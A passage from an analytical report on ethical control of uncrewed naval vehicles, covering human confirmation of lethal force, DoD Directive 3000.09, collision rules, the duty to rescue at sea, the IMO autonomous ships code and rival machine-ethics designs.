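| Hospital ship decoy | Guard a naval force | An enemy makes a hospital ship appear to transmit like a warship | Confirm the identification and permit any lethal force |

In the sailor mission, people need no special checkpoint because they are close enough to override the robot directly. The main danger is that the robot will get in the rescuers' way, so it must follow orders that keep it clear of them. It can also carry a loudspeaker or a light to help rescuers reach the sailor.

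The lifeboat mission removes that direct control, so the designers have to specify in advance what the robot does if the link fails or its fuel runs low. The designers also found that several constraints can apply at once but need careful design. "Stay with the lifeboat" and "return before the fuel runs out" will eventually conflict on any long search.

Lethal force becomes an option when the robot encounters pirates. The commander controls how fast the encounter escalates, from approach to warning to attack, and must confirm the identification and give the order before the robot may fire. The study leaves it to the people in charge to decide whether a robot that is nearly out of ammunition should fight to the finish or stand in reserve.

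The hospital ship mission has two versions. In the version without ethical control, the robots detect a warship's signals, have almost no means of checking them, and attack, committing a war crime. In the other version, the robots compare the signals with other information about the contact and need a person's permission to attack. They do not get it, so they raise the alarm and search for whoever planted the decoy. Brutzman and colleagues conclude that ethical control also improves the force's defence, because the robots then look for the real enemy.

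That argument is sound but incomplete. A robot that fires on a single signal is easy to trick, and a sensible enemy will exploit that. But the second version adds two safeguards at once, the comparison and the human permission, so it does not show how well either would work alone. It also assumes that both work. If the person sees only the message "warship signals detected, permission to attack?", they have no better evidence than the robot and might well agree. The safeguard needs information from a source the enemy has not corrupted, such as a camera image or the hospital ship's announced position.

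The group's AUV Workbench can display all four missions and show that a mission's steps fit together and that the robot goes where the orders send it. It provides no evidence on how often software would mistake a hospital ship for a warship, or how often an officer would notice the mistake. Brutzman and colleagues refer to simulated evidence of correctness for all four missions, but they also write that demonstrations of the method "are now needed for all missions". The second description seems closer to what they had in 2020.

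### Four levels of qualification

From the four missions, Brutzman and colleagues derive a scale for deciding what a robot may be trusted to do:

- Level 1, basic: lifesaving work close to the commander, such as recovering a sailor.
- Level 2, intermediate: lifesaving work far from the commander, such as search and rescue.
- Level 3, advanced: lifesaving or lethal force on long missions, with restraint throughout, such as countering pirates.
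- Level 4, operational standard: lifesaving or lethal force where an enemy interferes or deceives, such as protecting a naval force.

At level 4, a person has to confirm the identification and authorise lethal force, and any response has to be proportionate. The study recommends developing a qualification process for robots, based on the qualification cards that naval personnel complete before they take on a job. The process would include simulated scenarios, tests that use real hardware and software, and a review of the logs.

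The comparison with sailors is useful because it ties permission to a particular kind of mission. Recovering a hundred sailors does not show that a vehicle can recognise pirates. The levels rank missions by difficulty but do not set a pass mark, which an examiner would need. Showing that an error is rare also takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a robot asks to attack a protected ship in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, an examiner would need about 3,000 independent trials without such an error. Only simulation could provide that many trials, and the simulated signals would have to resemble real ones.

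A person qualifies partly by showing judgement in cases that the card does not list, and examiners reasonably assume that some of that judgement carries over to other cases. They have much less reason to assume this of a robot, so the tests should change the decoys, the weather and the position error from one run to the next. Otherwise the designers may tune the robot to four familiar scenarios.

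### Needing permission without a link

Both armed missions depend on a message from a person, and a robot at sea may be unable to receive one. If so, it can wait, abort the goal, act on authority that somebody granted in advance, or pass control to another ship.

Waiting works when nothing gets worse in the meantime. A robot shadowing pirates from a safe distance can hold its fire for an hour, though the merchant ship may suffer for it. The robot in front of the 20-knot ship has only 97 seconds to act. An order to wait therefore needs a time limit and a next step, like any other goal.

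Aborting is often the natural choice for an armed robot, since it can withdraw without hurting anybody, but it is a poor choice for a robot that has found a lifeboat. If the robot leaves at dusk, nobody may know where the survivors are by morning, and a legal duty to rescue may also apply. A better default would be to stay with the lifeboat, keep transmitting its position and leave only when the robot's fuel falls to a set reserve.

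Authority granted in advance covers more cases. Brutzman and colleagues let people authorise critical steps at the time or beforehand, in orders stored on the robot. They list "preset authorities" and "time-outs for delegation" among the ways to write rules of engagement into a mission. With a time-out, authority would presumably pass to the robot if no one answered within a set period.

Treating a lack of reply as permission is reasonable for moving out of a ship's way or switching on a beacon. It would be a serious mistake for lethal force, because an enemy could then cause an attack by jamming the link. A lack of reply to a request to fire should always mean "no". Advance permission to use force should name the target or type of target, the area and an expiry time. Without these limits, an officer may be approving an attack on a ship that nobody has seen yet.

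Passing control to another ship keeps a person involved. In the lifeboat mission, Brutzman and colleagues judge that a cooperating vessel could feasibly take over supervision partway through. The robot would need a working link to that vessel and proof that the vessel has the authority to take over. The new supervisor would need the orders, the log so far and the fuel state. The orders should specify whose commands the robot follows if the first ship regains contact.

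For the proof, the study proposes digital signatures, which let the robot confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It also proposes a shared blockchain record of every message, so that missing ones can be detected. One lost message can make an attack unlawful, for example if it withdrew permission to fire.

The robot can detect a gap in this kind of record only when a later message arrives. If message 41 follows message 39, the robot has evidence that it missed message 40. During complete silence, it can't tell whether no new orders were sent or the orders never got through. This is another reason for permission to expire automatically. Checking the signature also won't catch a mistaken order from the right officer.

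Brutzman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people can keep control of robots over long distances, even when an enemy interferes with communications. That is true if control means deciding in advance what the robot may do and what it does when nobody answers. But if control means being able to step in when something goes wrong, people lose it while the link is down, however well written their orders and however secure their messages.

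### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy on this point is looser than the naval group's design. The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012 and was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its central requirement is that designers have to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army.

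The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended, it has to break off or get further input from an operator. This requirement resembles a naval goal with a time limit and a boundary.

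The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, as Lawfare points out, although people inside and outside the Pentagon often believe that it does. Nor did the original version require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in it. The original version required senior officials to rigorously review an autonomous weapon before anyone could develop it, with some exemptions. Under the 2023 wording about "appropriate levels", a commander might still exercise judgement by choosing where and when to release a weapon, and then let it find its own targets.

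Officials have described the policy as stricter than this. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe how the Pentagon uses its weapons, but the directive's text doesn't require it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* adds that some weapons are technically capable of acting autonomously and remain semi-autonomous only because policy requires it. Somebody could change the setting that makes these weapons wait for human approval.

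The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the January 2023 text is still the latest one that outsiders can check.

In a letter to the secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) worried that a quick rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. He described the existing rules as ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area and allow people to stop their use. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the rules' central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no clear definition, and a bill the Senate panel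 approved would define it.

The June memorandum requires the military's AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This requirement fits undersea robots badly, because nobody can monitor or correct a submerged robot that is out of contact for twelve hours. The memorandum does not specify whether limits set before launch are an acceptable substitute, and the new directive would be a good place to answer that.

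Brutzman and colleagues described the naval group's approach as semi-autonomous in 2013, citing the Pentagon's 2012 guidance. The group's missions would also comply with the 2023 directive, because they require a person to order or permit lethal force. This is more human involvement than the directive calls for, but how much it helps is an open question.

### Confirmation under time pressure

Critics of human confirmation argue that it can become a formality. A person who has a few seconds, a screen full of alarms and a computer's recommendation may press "approve" without thinking it through, in which case the computer has in effect made a decision that the orders record as human.

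The false alarms described above make this more likely. In the waters where one contact in 1,000 is hostile, an officer would receive about eleven alarms for every 1,000 contacts, and ten would be false. An officer who trusts the software would approve attacks on harmless ships, while one who has learned that the alarms are nearly always wrong might dismiss the real one. Giving each officer several robots to supervise would make either habit worse, but the 2020 study presents one ship's ability to supervise several robots in different places as an advantage.

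More time does not guarantee a better decision either. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. Seven minutes is slightly more than the warning time in the 20-knot ship example. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's own computers had recorded it climbing. The captain authorised the missile launch even though he had trained people and correct data in the same room.

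Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to some time-critical defence. An inspector can check a fixed number more easily than a requirement for "appropriate levels" of human judgment. But five seconds gives a person time to read the system's label for a target, not to check whether it is right. The exemption for urgent defence also covers the situations in which people are most likely to approve without thinking.

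The pirate mission handles this better because the robot can follow, warn and keep its distance, which lets the commander control the pace and ask for another look before deciding. Designers can't always provide that time, particularly against a missile. Where they can, the robot should reach the checkpoint while retreat is still possible and send its evidence along with its conclusion. A message such as "Warship signals, but the outline matches a hospital ship" lets an officer weigh the evidence instead of reacting by reflex to "Hostile, 99%".

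A navy could also measure whether confirmation has become a formality. During rehearsals with the workload and speed of a real mission, instructors could slip in decoys that an alert officer ought to reject and count how many the officers approve. If they approve nearly all of them, the checkpoint records who was responsible but does very little to protect the hospital ship.

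## What do collision rules and the duty to rescue require of an uncrewed vessel?

Some rules apply at sea whether or not an operator includes them in the mission orders. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), agreed in 1972, set out how vessels must avoid each other, and other treaties require ships to help people in distress. Because the collision rules limit how a vessel carries out its mission, designers can turn many of them into constraints. The duty to rescue, however, can require a vessel to abandon its mission to help.

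The COLREGs cover any craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". Ireland's version, the *Merchant Shipping (Collision Regulations) (Ships and Water Craft on the Water) Order* (Irish Statute Book, 2012), applies them to craft on or above the surface. A submerged robot is therefore outside these rules until it surfaces for a position fix. Even then, a two-metre robot that carries only instruments may not count as a means of transportation, but its operator would be unwise to rely on that argument when there is a risk of collision.

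### Head-on, crossing and overtaking

The main steering rules for power-driven vessels in sight of each other distinguish three kinds of encounter.

| Encounter | Position of the vessels | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Each is ahead or nearly ahead of the other, on roughly opposite courses | Both turn to starboard (right) |
| Crossing | Their paths cross at an angle | The vessel with the other on its starboard side keeps clear and avoids crossing ahead |
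| Overtaking | One comes up from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam (its sideways direction) | The overtaking vessel keeps clear |

When two vessels cross paths or one overtakes the other, the vessel that must keep clear is called the give-way vessel. The other, called the stand-on vessel, holds its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict its path.

Software needs exact boundaries between these cases. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, built a run-time monitor that treats a vessel within 10° of the bow as head-on and one between 10° and 112.5° to starboard as crossing. The 112.5° follows from the overtaking rule, but the 10° is a designer's choice, because the law defines head-on only as "ahead or nearly ahead". With the 10° boundary, the robot has to turn for an oncoming ship 9° to port (left), but at 11° it is the stand-on vessel and has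 to hold its course.

The COLREGs help by settling doubtful cases. If a vessel is in any doubt about whether a risk of collision exists, whether an encounter is head-on, or whether it is overtaking, it must assume so. Such rules are easy to program if the software can recognise doubt. Dietrich and colleagues' monitor calculates where the other vessel could be over the next few seconds, then finds the lowest and highest values of each condition across those positions. If one value meets the condition and the other does not, the case is doubtful, and a designer can have the robot treat the condition as true. In tests on model vessels in waves, the monitor detected risk better than existing measures.

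### One crossing worked through

Suppose an uncrewed boat is heading north at 10 knots. A ferry 4,000 metres away, 45° to starboard, is heading west at the same speed. The ferry's bearing stays at 45° as the distance shrinks, which the COLREGs treat as a sign of collision risk. If neither vessel acts, they will collide in about nine minutes. The boat has the ferry on its starboard side, so it must give way.

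The operator wants the boat to stay at least 1,000 metres from the ferry. When the two speeds are equal and the boat turns through an angle θ at distance D, the closest approach is

D × sin(θ/2).

The boat therefore needs a turn of at least 2 × arcsin(1,000/D).

| Time spent waiting | Distance when the boat turns | Smallest sufficient turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 m | 29° |
| 2.3 minutes | 3,000 m | 39° |
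| 4.6 minutes | 2,000 m | 60° |
| 5.7 minutes | 1,500 m | 84° |

These figures assume that the boat turns instantly and the ferry holds its course.

A distance limit alone is not enough. If the boat turned 29° to port, it would also stay 1,000 metres away, but it would cross in front of the ferry. The constraint has to include the direction of the turn and a deadline. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses two deadlines, requiring the vessel to manoeuvre within a time tₘ and resolve the collision risk within 2tₘ. A simplified version for the boat is

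G(crossing → (F≤tₘ starboard_turn ∧ F≤2tₘ ¬risk)),

where F≤t means "at some point within time t". If tₘ is one minute, the ferry may be 436 metres closer by the time the boat turns, so the smallest sufficient turn rises from 29° to 33°.

The boat could meet this formula and still break the law, because Rule 8 requires a change of course large enough for the other vessel's crew to notice and advises against a series of small ones. Seventeen 2° turns would put the boat on a suitable heading, but the ferry's captain might spend most of that minute unsure whether it was giving way.

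### Terms that resist coding

The operator chose the 1,000-metre figure in this example. The COLREGs require vessels to pass at a "safe distance" but give no number, and *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that the term has no standard quantitative definition. No single number would suit all waters, because vessels cannot pass 1,000 metres apart in a canal, and passing at 20 metres in the open sea is reckless.

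The give-way vessel must take "early and substantial action". The turn it needs grows steadily as it waits, with no obvious point at which early becomes late. A designer can set a deadline for the turn, but a court may later disagree with it.

"Good seamanship" is harder to code because it includes precautions that the rules do not list. Rule 2 holds the owner, master and crew responsible for neglecting any precaution required by the ordinary practice of seamen or by special circumstances. A sailor might slow down near a dinghy full of children even when there is no danger of collision. A designer can program that precaution, but the rule is meant for cases that nobody has listed.

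Language models might recognise more of these cases, but they can miss even a listed duty. *WaterVideoQA* (2026), a test of video understanding on waterways, includes an example with a boat directly ahead. A general-purpose model answered that the vessel should slow down and wait. The paper's own system, which looks up the relevant rule first, correctly answered that the vessel should turn to starboard. One example is weak evidence of how often such errors occur, but it is a good reason to keep the listed rules in a separate checker.

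Rule 2 also lets a vessel depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. A planner that treats every rule as unbreakable cannot use this permission, while one that only penalises violations may break a rule when there is no immediate danger. One solution is to allow a departure only when the software predicts that every compliant manoeuvre will end in a collision. This test depends on the accuracy of the prediction, and it may delay the departure until very little room is left.

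The stand-on vessel has a similar timing problem. It must first hold its course and speed. It may act once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, and it must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. To identify that point, the robot has to estimate how quickly an unfamiliar ship can turn or stop.

Rule 5 requires a look-out "by sight and hearing". The crossing rule applies only to vessels in sight of each other, which means that one can observe the other visually. For an uncrewed vessel, a camera feed watched by a person ashore probably meets both requirements, but it is less clear whether a camera and an image classifier do.

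People find these rules difficult too. According to the 2025 review of decision support, an analysis of 513 reported collisions found that violations of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. A robot that follows the rules imperfectly could still improve on human crews, but a designer would need comparable accident rates for crewed and uncrewed vessels to show this.

### When two duties collide

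The encounter rules are written for pairs of vessels, so a third vessel can create contradictory duties. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vessel that must hold its course because another is overtaking it, but must also turn because a third is crossing from starboard. The COLREGs put avoiding collisions above following the encounter rules, but they do not specify which encounter rule takes precedence when two conflict.

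Lercher and colleagues let regulators rank legal concerns only where the law supports a ranking, and leave the others unranked. Their software applies this partial ranking to all the vessels in an encounter and looks for a set of routes in which no vessel could improve its outcome by changing only its own route. Operators can add private preferences, such as saving fuel, but these can only narrow the choice among legally acceptable routes. In seven encounters with up to four vessels, the software could show that every remaining violation was unavoidable, either because other legal requirements forced it or because no available manoeuvre would have prevented it. An investigator would find these explanations much more useful than a single penalty score.

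A simpler system may deal with nearby ships one at a time. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a stress test of such a system, in which a program varies the paths of two other ships and searches for combinations that cause a collision. Pre-launch tests with only two vessels at a time would miss this kind of failure.

### Encounters and failures in recent tests

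| Test | Encounters or runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated canals, two or four vessels | 780 runs | No collisions or deadlocks |
| Two scaled boats outdoors | 20 encounters | No collisions or rule violations |
| Lercher and colleagues, two to four vessels | 7 encounters | Every rule violation was unavoidable |
| Simulated open sea | 4,049 scenarios | No collisions when every vessel used the same rule-following model |

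The canal and outdoor results come from Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways*. Their planner generates many possible command sequences for its own vessel and those nearby, so it can predict that another boat will make room. It adds a penalty for each predicted rule violation and favours the sequences with the lowest total penalties. This lets it break a rule if no compliant manoeuvre exists, though the law allows this to avoid immediate danger, not merely to make progress.

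The outdoor trial covered ten head-on and ten crossing encounters. Zero failures in 20 independent trials would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The 780 simulated runs would lower that limit to below 0.4%, but only for traffic like that in the simulation. The planner also takes the other vessels' positions and speeds as given, so the results don't show whether it would detect a kayak.

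The open-sea scenarios come from *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025). When all vessels used the model, about 97% reached their goals. This is good evidence that its version of the rules is consistent. But real traffic includes people who ignore the rules, and the 513 collisions suggest that they cause much of the danger.

Larger trials are under way. Japan is using four vessels and two remote operations centres in the second stage of its autonomous ship project, according to the *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111th Session* from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The report gives no count of encounters or failures in those trials, which a regulator would need to compare these vessels with crewed ships.

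### Two accidents in US Navy tests

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents during US Navy tests of uncrewed boats. In July, off California, one boat stalled and another hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water.

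A run-time check could plausibly have prevented the July collision. A filter can cut the throttle whenever an object ahead is within stopping distance, without classifying the encounter or determining why the other boat has stopped. The filter needs a sensor that can detect a low boat at speed, and it has to keep working when the main navigation software fails.

The towing accident calls for an even simpler rule, "no engine power while under tow". Ordinary collision software would not help, because the danger came from the vessel's own engine and a rope. The robot may also be unable to detect the rope, so the crew should activate the rule with a switch before attaching the rope. A switch that physically disconnects the engine would be better, because a software fault could not override it.

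### Who has to rescue whom?

Under Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states must require the masters of their ships to help anyone they find in danger of being lost at sea. Masters must also go to people in distress when they learn of the need, as far as this is reasonable. Neither duty requires them to put the ship, its crew or its passengers in serious danger.

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) places a duty to rescue directly on the ship's master. Under Chapter V, regulation 33, a master who is able to help and receives information from any source that people are in distress must go to them with all speed. A master who does not go must record the reason in the ship's log. Chapter V exempts warships, but Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not. In war, Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention also requires the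 parties to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick.

The duty to rescue falls on a vessel's "master", so how it applies to an uncrewed vessel is disputed. On a narrow reading, the duty applies to nobody if there is no master aboard. On a broader reading, it passes to whoever commands the vessel from shore, and the state must make sure that somebody is in command. The broader reading is more convincing, because otherwise a shipowner could escape the duty by removing the crew.

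The duty to rescue still leaves open how much an uncrewed vessel must do. The vessel has no crew or passengers to endanger, so there are fewer excuses for keeping it away. But it may have no way to lift a person out of the water, which limits what anyone can reasonably expect of it. Some ethicists argue that states should require uncrewed warships to be able to give at least some help with search and rescue. This seems right, since a navy that could have fitted a life raft should not be excused from helping because it left one out.

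### Rescue as a new goal

A robot can satisfy most constraints by doing nothing or moving away. For example, if it must stay 1,000 metres from ships, it can turn back. It cannot satisfy a duty to rescue this way, because leaving would breach that duty.

Under the law, rescue is a task with a defined end. The amended search and rescue convention, as published by the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation (IFRC, 2020), defines a search as an operation to locate people in distress and a rescue as an operation to retrieve them, meet their initial medical and other needs, and take them to a place of safety. In mission orders, each would be a goal that can succeed or fail.

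An operator could try to write the duty to rescue as a constraint, such as "no person in distress goes without help". When a distress call arrived, the robot would report an imminent violation and take the branch its orders specify. In the naval search-and-sample mission, that branch leads to the rendezvous, the trip home or an abort, so the robot would leave the people in the water. It would attempt a rescue only if the operator had added a rescue goal for the branch to lead to.

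The new goal also needs its own constraints. The naval mission keeps the robot 1,000 metres from every surface contact it detects, and a lifeboat is a surface contact. If that rule applied during a rescue, the robot could never get close enough to help. The robot would still have to stay clear of other ships and avoid running into swimmers. As with the constraint on detecting ships, the orders need a companion rule requiring that the robot be able to receive distress calls.

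The orders must then specify what the robot does after the rescue. Suppose a distress call can interrupt any of the five goals, but only once, and the rescue either succeeds or fails. The 57 possible sequences of outcomes become 225 if the robot always goes home afterwards, or 513 if it resumes the interrupted goal. Resuming also breaks the group's original ban on loops. Going home is the better default for a small robot with a limited battery.

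### What the autonomous ships code requires

IMO adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July as a voluntary instrument, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. An IMO committee is due to work on a framework for collecting experience with the voluntary code at its December 2026 session.

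IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships and excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service, so it does not apply to the naval group's vehicles. IMO invites governments to apply the code to ships under 500 gross tonnage "as far as practicable", which could extend it to some small commercial craft.

Under the code, autonomous ships should comply with the COLREGs as they stand. Changes of course and speed should be "timely" and should not create another situation with intolerable risk. This leaves designers with the same undefined terms. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) lists interpreting the COLREGs and turning them into algorithms as continuing challenges.

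Under the code, every autonomous ship should have one human master at any given time, aboard or at a remote operations centre, and the master must be aboard if anyone else is. For the ships the code covers, this largely answers the claim that nobody holds the duty to rescue. However, the committee decided that the code did not yet need separate provisions on delegating the master's duties, so the code does not settle how much of the work the master can leave to software.

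An earlier review of safety treaties, summarised in IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, had identified search and rescue as a possible gap. Marine Link's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025) reported that the committee decided in June 2025 that uncrewed ships should be able to assist people in distress. The final code requires each ship to have its own plan enabling the master to help. People being rescued should be able to use the rescue equipment without a crew, stay safely aboard until they reach a place of safety, and communicate with the remote operations centre.

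Under the code, the navigation system should also get the master's approval before it changes a voyage plan it has received. A diversion to a lifeboat is presumably such a change, so a person would normally still decide whether to attempt a rescue. This resembles the naval rule that nothing should alter the orders after an officer approves them. Requiring approval works poorly if the link fails when a distress call arrives, unless the master has approved a rescue branch in advance.

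For such failures, the code requires predefined fallback states, which a ship enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. These serve the same purpose as the exception branch in naval orders, but designers must also assess the risks of each fallback state and show that it avoids making matters worse. For example, stopping the engine in a strong current near a diver would not meet this requirement.

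The code may not settle the wider legal dispute. The Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* raises the code's relationship to the law of the sea as an open issue, partly because a technical committee negotiated the code. A voluntary safety code cannot by itself change whom Article 98 binds.

### How free of moral hazards is the underwater environment?

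Underwater robots are appealing partly because they avoid most of the collision rules while submerged. In 2013, Brutzman and colleagues called the underwater environment relatively free of moral hazards, but allowed for exceptions, including "the occasional whale", marine sanctuaries and drift nets. Their argument mainly concerned the risk of harming civilians in war. It is reasonable for deep water far from shore, but much weaker near coasts, where robots survey harbours, inspect pipelines and map bays.

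George Lucas, who co-wrote the 2013 work, later gave more weight to the difficulties. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) expected uncrewed underwater and surface vehicles to raise "unique and complex ethical questions" in war at sea. This is consistent with the earlier comparison with land and air, but it suggests that having fewer bystanders would not make the remaining decisions simple.

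Divers pose the clearest problem. A boat flying a dive flag is easy to spot from the surface, but a submerged robot cannot see the flag, and a diver who walked in from the beach may not have one.

Fishing gear can be a long way from the boat that tows it. Suppose a trawler lets out three metres of cable for every metre of depth, and the cable runs straight to the net. At a depth of 100 metres, the net is about 280 metres behind the boat, so a robot that stays 1,000 metres from the trawler will avoid the net. At 400 metres, the net is about 1,130 metres behind, and the robot could keep the same distance from the trawler and still swim into the net. A drift net may have no boat nearby, and its thin mesh can be hard to detect by sonar.

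Marine mammals pose a different difficulty, because the sonar a robot uses to avoid collisions can also harm them. In March 2000, 17 whales and dolphins stranded in the Bahamas after US Navy ships used powerful sonar nearby, and a government investigation identified the sonar as the most plausible cause. A small survey robot's sonar is far too weak to pose the same danger. But fitting a louder sonar to meet a constraint on detecting ships may break one on disturbing whales. Listening without emitting sound avoids this conflict but misses silent whales.

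A rule about seabed cables matters mainly when a robot anchors, lands or takes a sample, because a robot that stays well above the bottom is unlikely to damage one. The harm could still be large. When a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, repairs took about five weeks. Before a robot touches the bottom, it should check that the nearest charted cable is farther away than its position error and the chart's error combined. If it has drifted for two hours without a position fix, it should not take the sample.

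## Is ethical behaviour only ordinary tasking with limits added?

A rule such as "take no sample if the position is too uncertain" fits easily into ordinary orders. Brutzman and colleagues hold that robot ethics in general works this way, calling ethical tasking "a modification of regular tasking, not an entirely new philosophical paradigm". Other researchers think robots need moral reasoning of their own. The two sides disagree most about cases that whoever wrote the orders did not expect.

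### What crews already do

The naval argument is based on how human crews work. A submarine crew on patrol follows its orders and rules of engagement, which already specify where it may go and what it may attack, so it doesn't work out the ethics of each manoeuvre from first principles. A robot that follows the same orders under loose supervision should therefore stay within the same limits without any moral reasoning of its own.

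Brutzman and colleagues also examined many kinds of missions for crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and found that most ethical decisions consisted of observing limits on action. Many of these limits, such as rules for safe navigation, apply to civilian vessels too. They concluded that ethics does not require a new class of missions or a new kind of decision-making program. The operator plans the mission as usual, within the constraints.

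A person whom a court could hold accountable must also be able to understand the orders before the robot receives them. A program that reasoned very well about morality would not meet this requirement if nobody could predict its conclusions. This is the group's best argument because it holds however good machine reasoning becomes.

Their claim that people in military units deal with these challenges "without ethical quandaries" goes too far. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe a counterexample, the soldier's dilemma, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The law may allow a soldier to shoot an armed child in self-defence, but a soldier who has another way out may still think it wrong. The thesis needs only the weaker claim that clear orders settle most decisions in advance and people can handle the rest.

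### Three rival designs

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is a separate module that can veto an attack proposed by the robot's controller. Designers can also use this arrangement for other jobs, such as health care. Dennis and Fisher describe a later governor that monitors a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver, and steps in with words or gestures.

In Arkin's project, "guilt" is a number that rises when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted. If the number passes a threshold, the system disables the robot's weapons. An officer could write almost the same rule as an ordinary constraint. Brutzman and colleagues therefore made the project sound more exotic than it is when they described it in 2013 as depending on strong artificial intelligence and a robotic version of guilt.

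In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz wants moral reasoning throughout the robot's decision-making. He starts with a robot that has the rule "in situation S, do action A", where A is wrong, and tries to repair it.

| Repair | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Forbid A | The robot does nothing, which may also be wrong |
| Forbid inaction too, and choose the best permitted action | Every action may be forbidden |
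| In that case, choose the action with the highest utility (a score for how useful it is) | The score may leave out harm to people |
| Add moral costs to the score | Ordinary costs may still outweigh them |

In his example of the last problem, a robot calls for help and waits instead of carrying a badly wounded person to hospital, because carrying the person would use more energy. He concludes that designers should build the robot's decisions around explicit norms, principles and values rather than keep adding fixes.

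The table's criticisms of a bare list of forbidden actions are fair, but the methods that rank violations deal with several of these problems. A ranking that puts a person's life above energy use would settle the hospital example. Scheutz acknowledges that nobody yet knows what human moral competence consists of, but he wants the work to start anyway because robots are already entering human societies.

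Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, argue that ethical control will be "at best dangerously brittle" unless designers build it into the operating system, the software through which other programs use the hardware. They favour deontic logic but allow other ways of mechanising moral or legal principles.

A check at the level of individual commands could cover every program on the robot, including any added later. A governor that inspects only proposed attacks would miss commands that a new program sends straight to the weapon. However, the command "turn the rudder five degrees" carries no information about divers, so the check would still depend on the robot's model of its surroundings. The naval group could place a few fixed limits at this level without giving up its thesis.

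### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of machine ethics in 2006, and his terms help to locate the disagreement.

| Kind of agent | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions can help or harm people, whether or not anyone intends this | A coffee machine |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in precautions against harm | A robot with collision avoidance |
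| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies and processes ethical information and decides what to do | A robot that weighs one duty against another |
| Full ethical agent | It has consciousness, intentions and free will | An adult human |

Scheutz wants explicit agents, and so do Govindarajulu and Bringsjord. Dennis and Fisher class Arkin's governor as an explicit agent. The naval robot is mostly an implicit agent. Its orders list the constraints separately, but its top level handles the report "constraint" like any other report, and later versions use the same branch for low fuel.

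The boundary is less sharp than the terms suggest. The governor tests whether a formula about landmarks is true, and the naval robot tests whether a ship is within 1,000 metres. If an engineer renamed the naval constraints "prohibitions", the robot would seem more explicitly ethical but behave exactly as before. Comparing the situations each design can handle is more useful than classifying the designs by these terms.

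Extra branches in the mission orders can handle a duty or a conflict between rules that somebody foresaw. They can also handle a wrongful order if it breaks a limit set by someone other than the person giving the order. The robot must refer judgements of degree to a person. It can do the same with unforeseen situations, but only if it recognises them.

### A call for help in the middle of a mission

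Scheutz describes a military transport robot that is carrying wounded people when missing soldiers call it from behind enemy lines. It decides not to go back, and the soldiers may die. The robot breaks no prohibition, so a list of limits would not change its decision.

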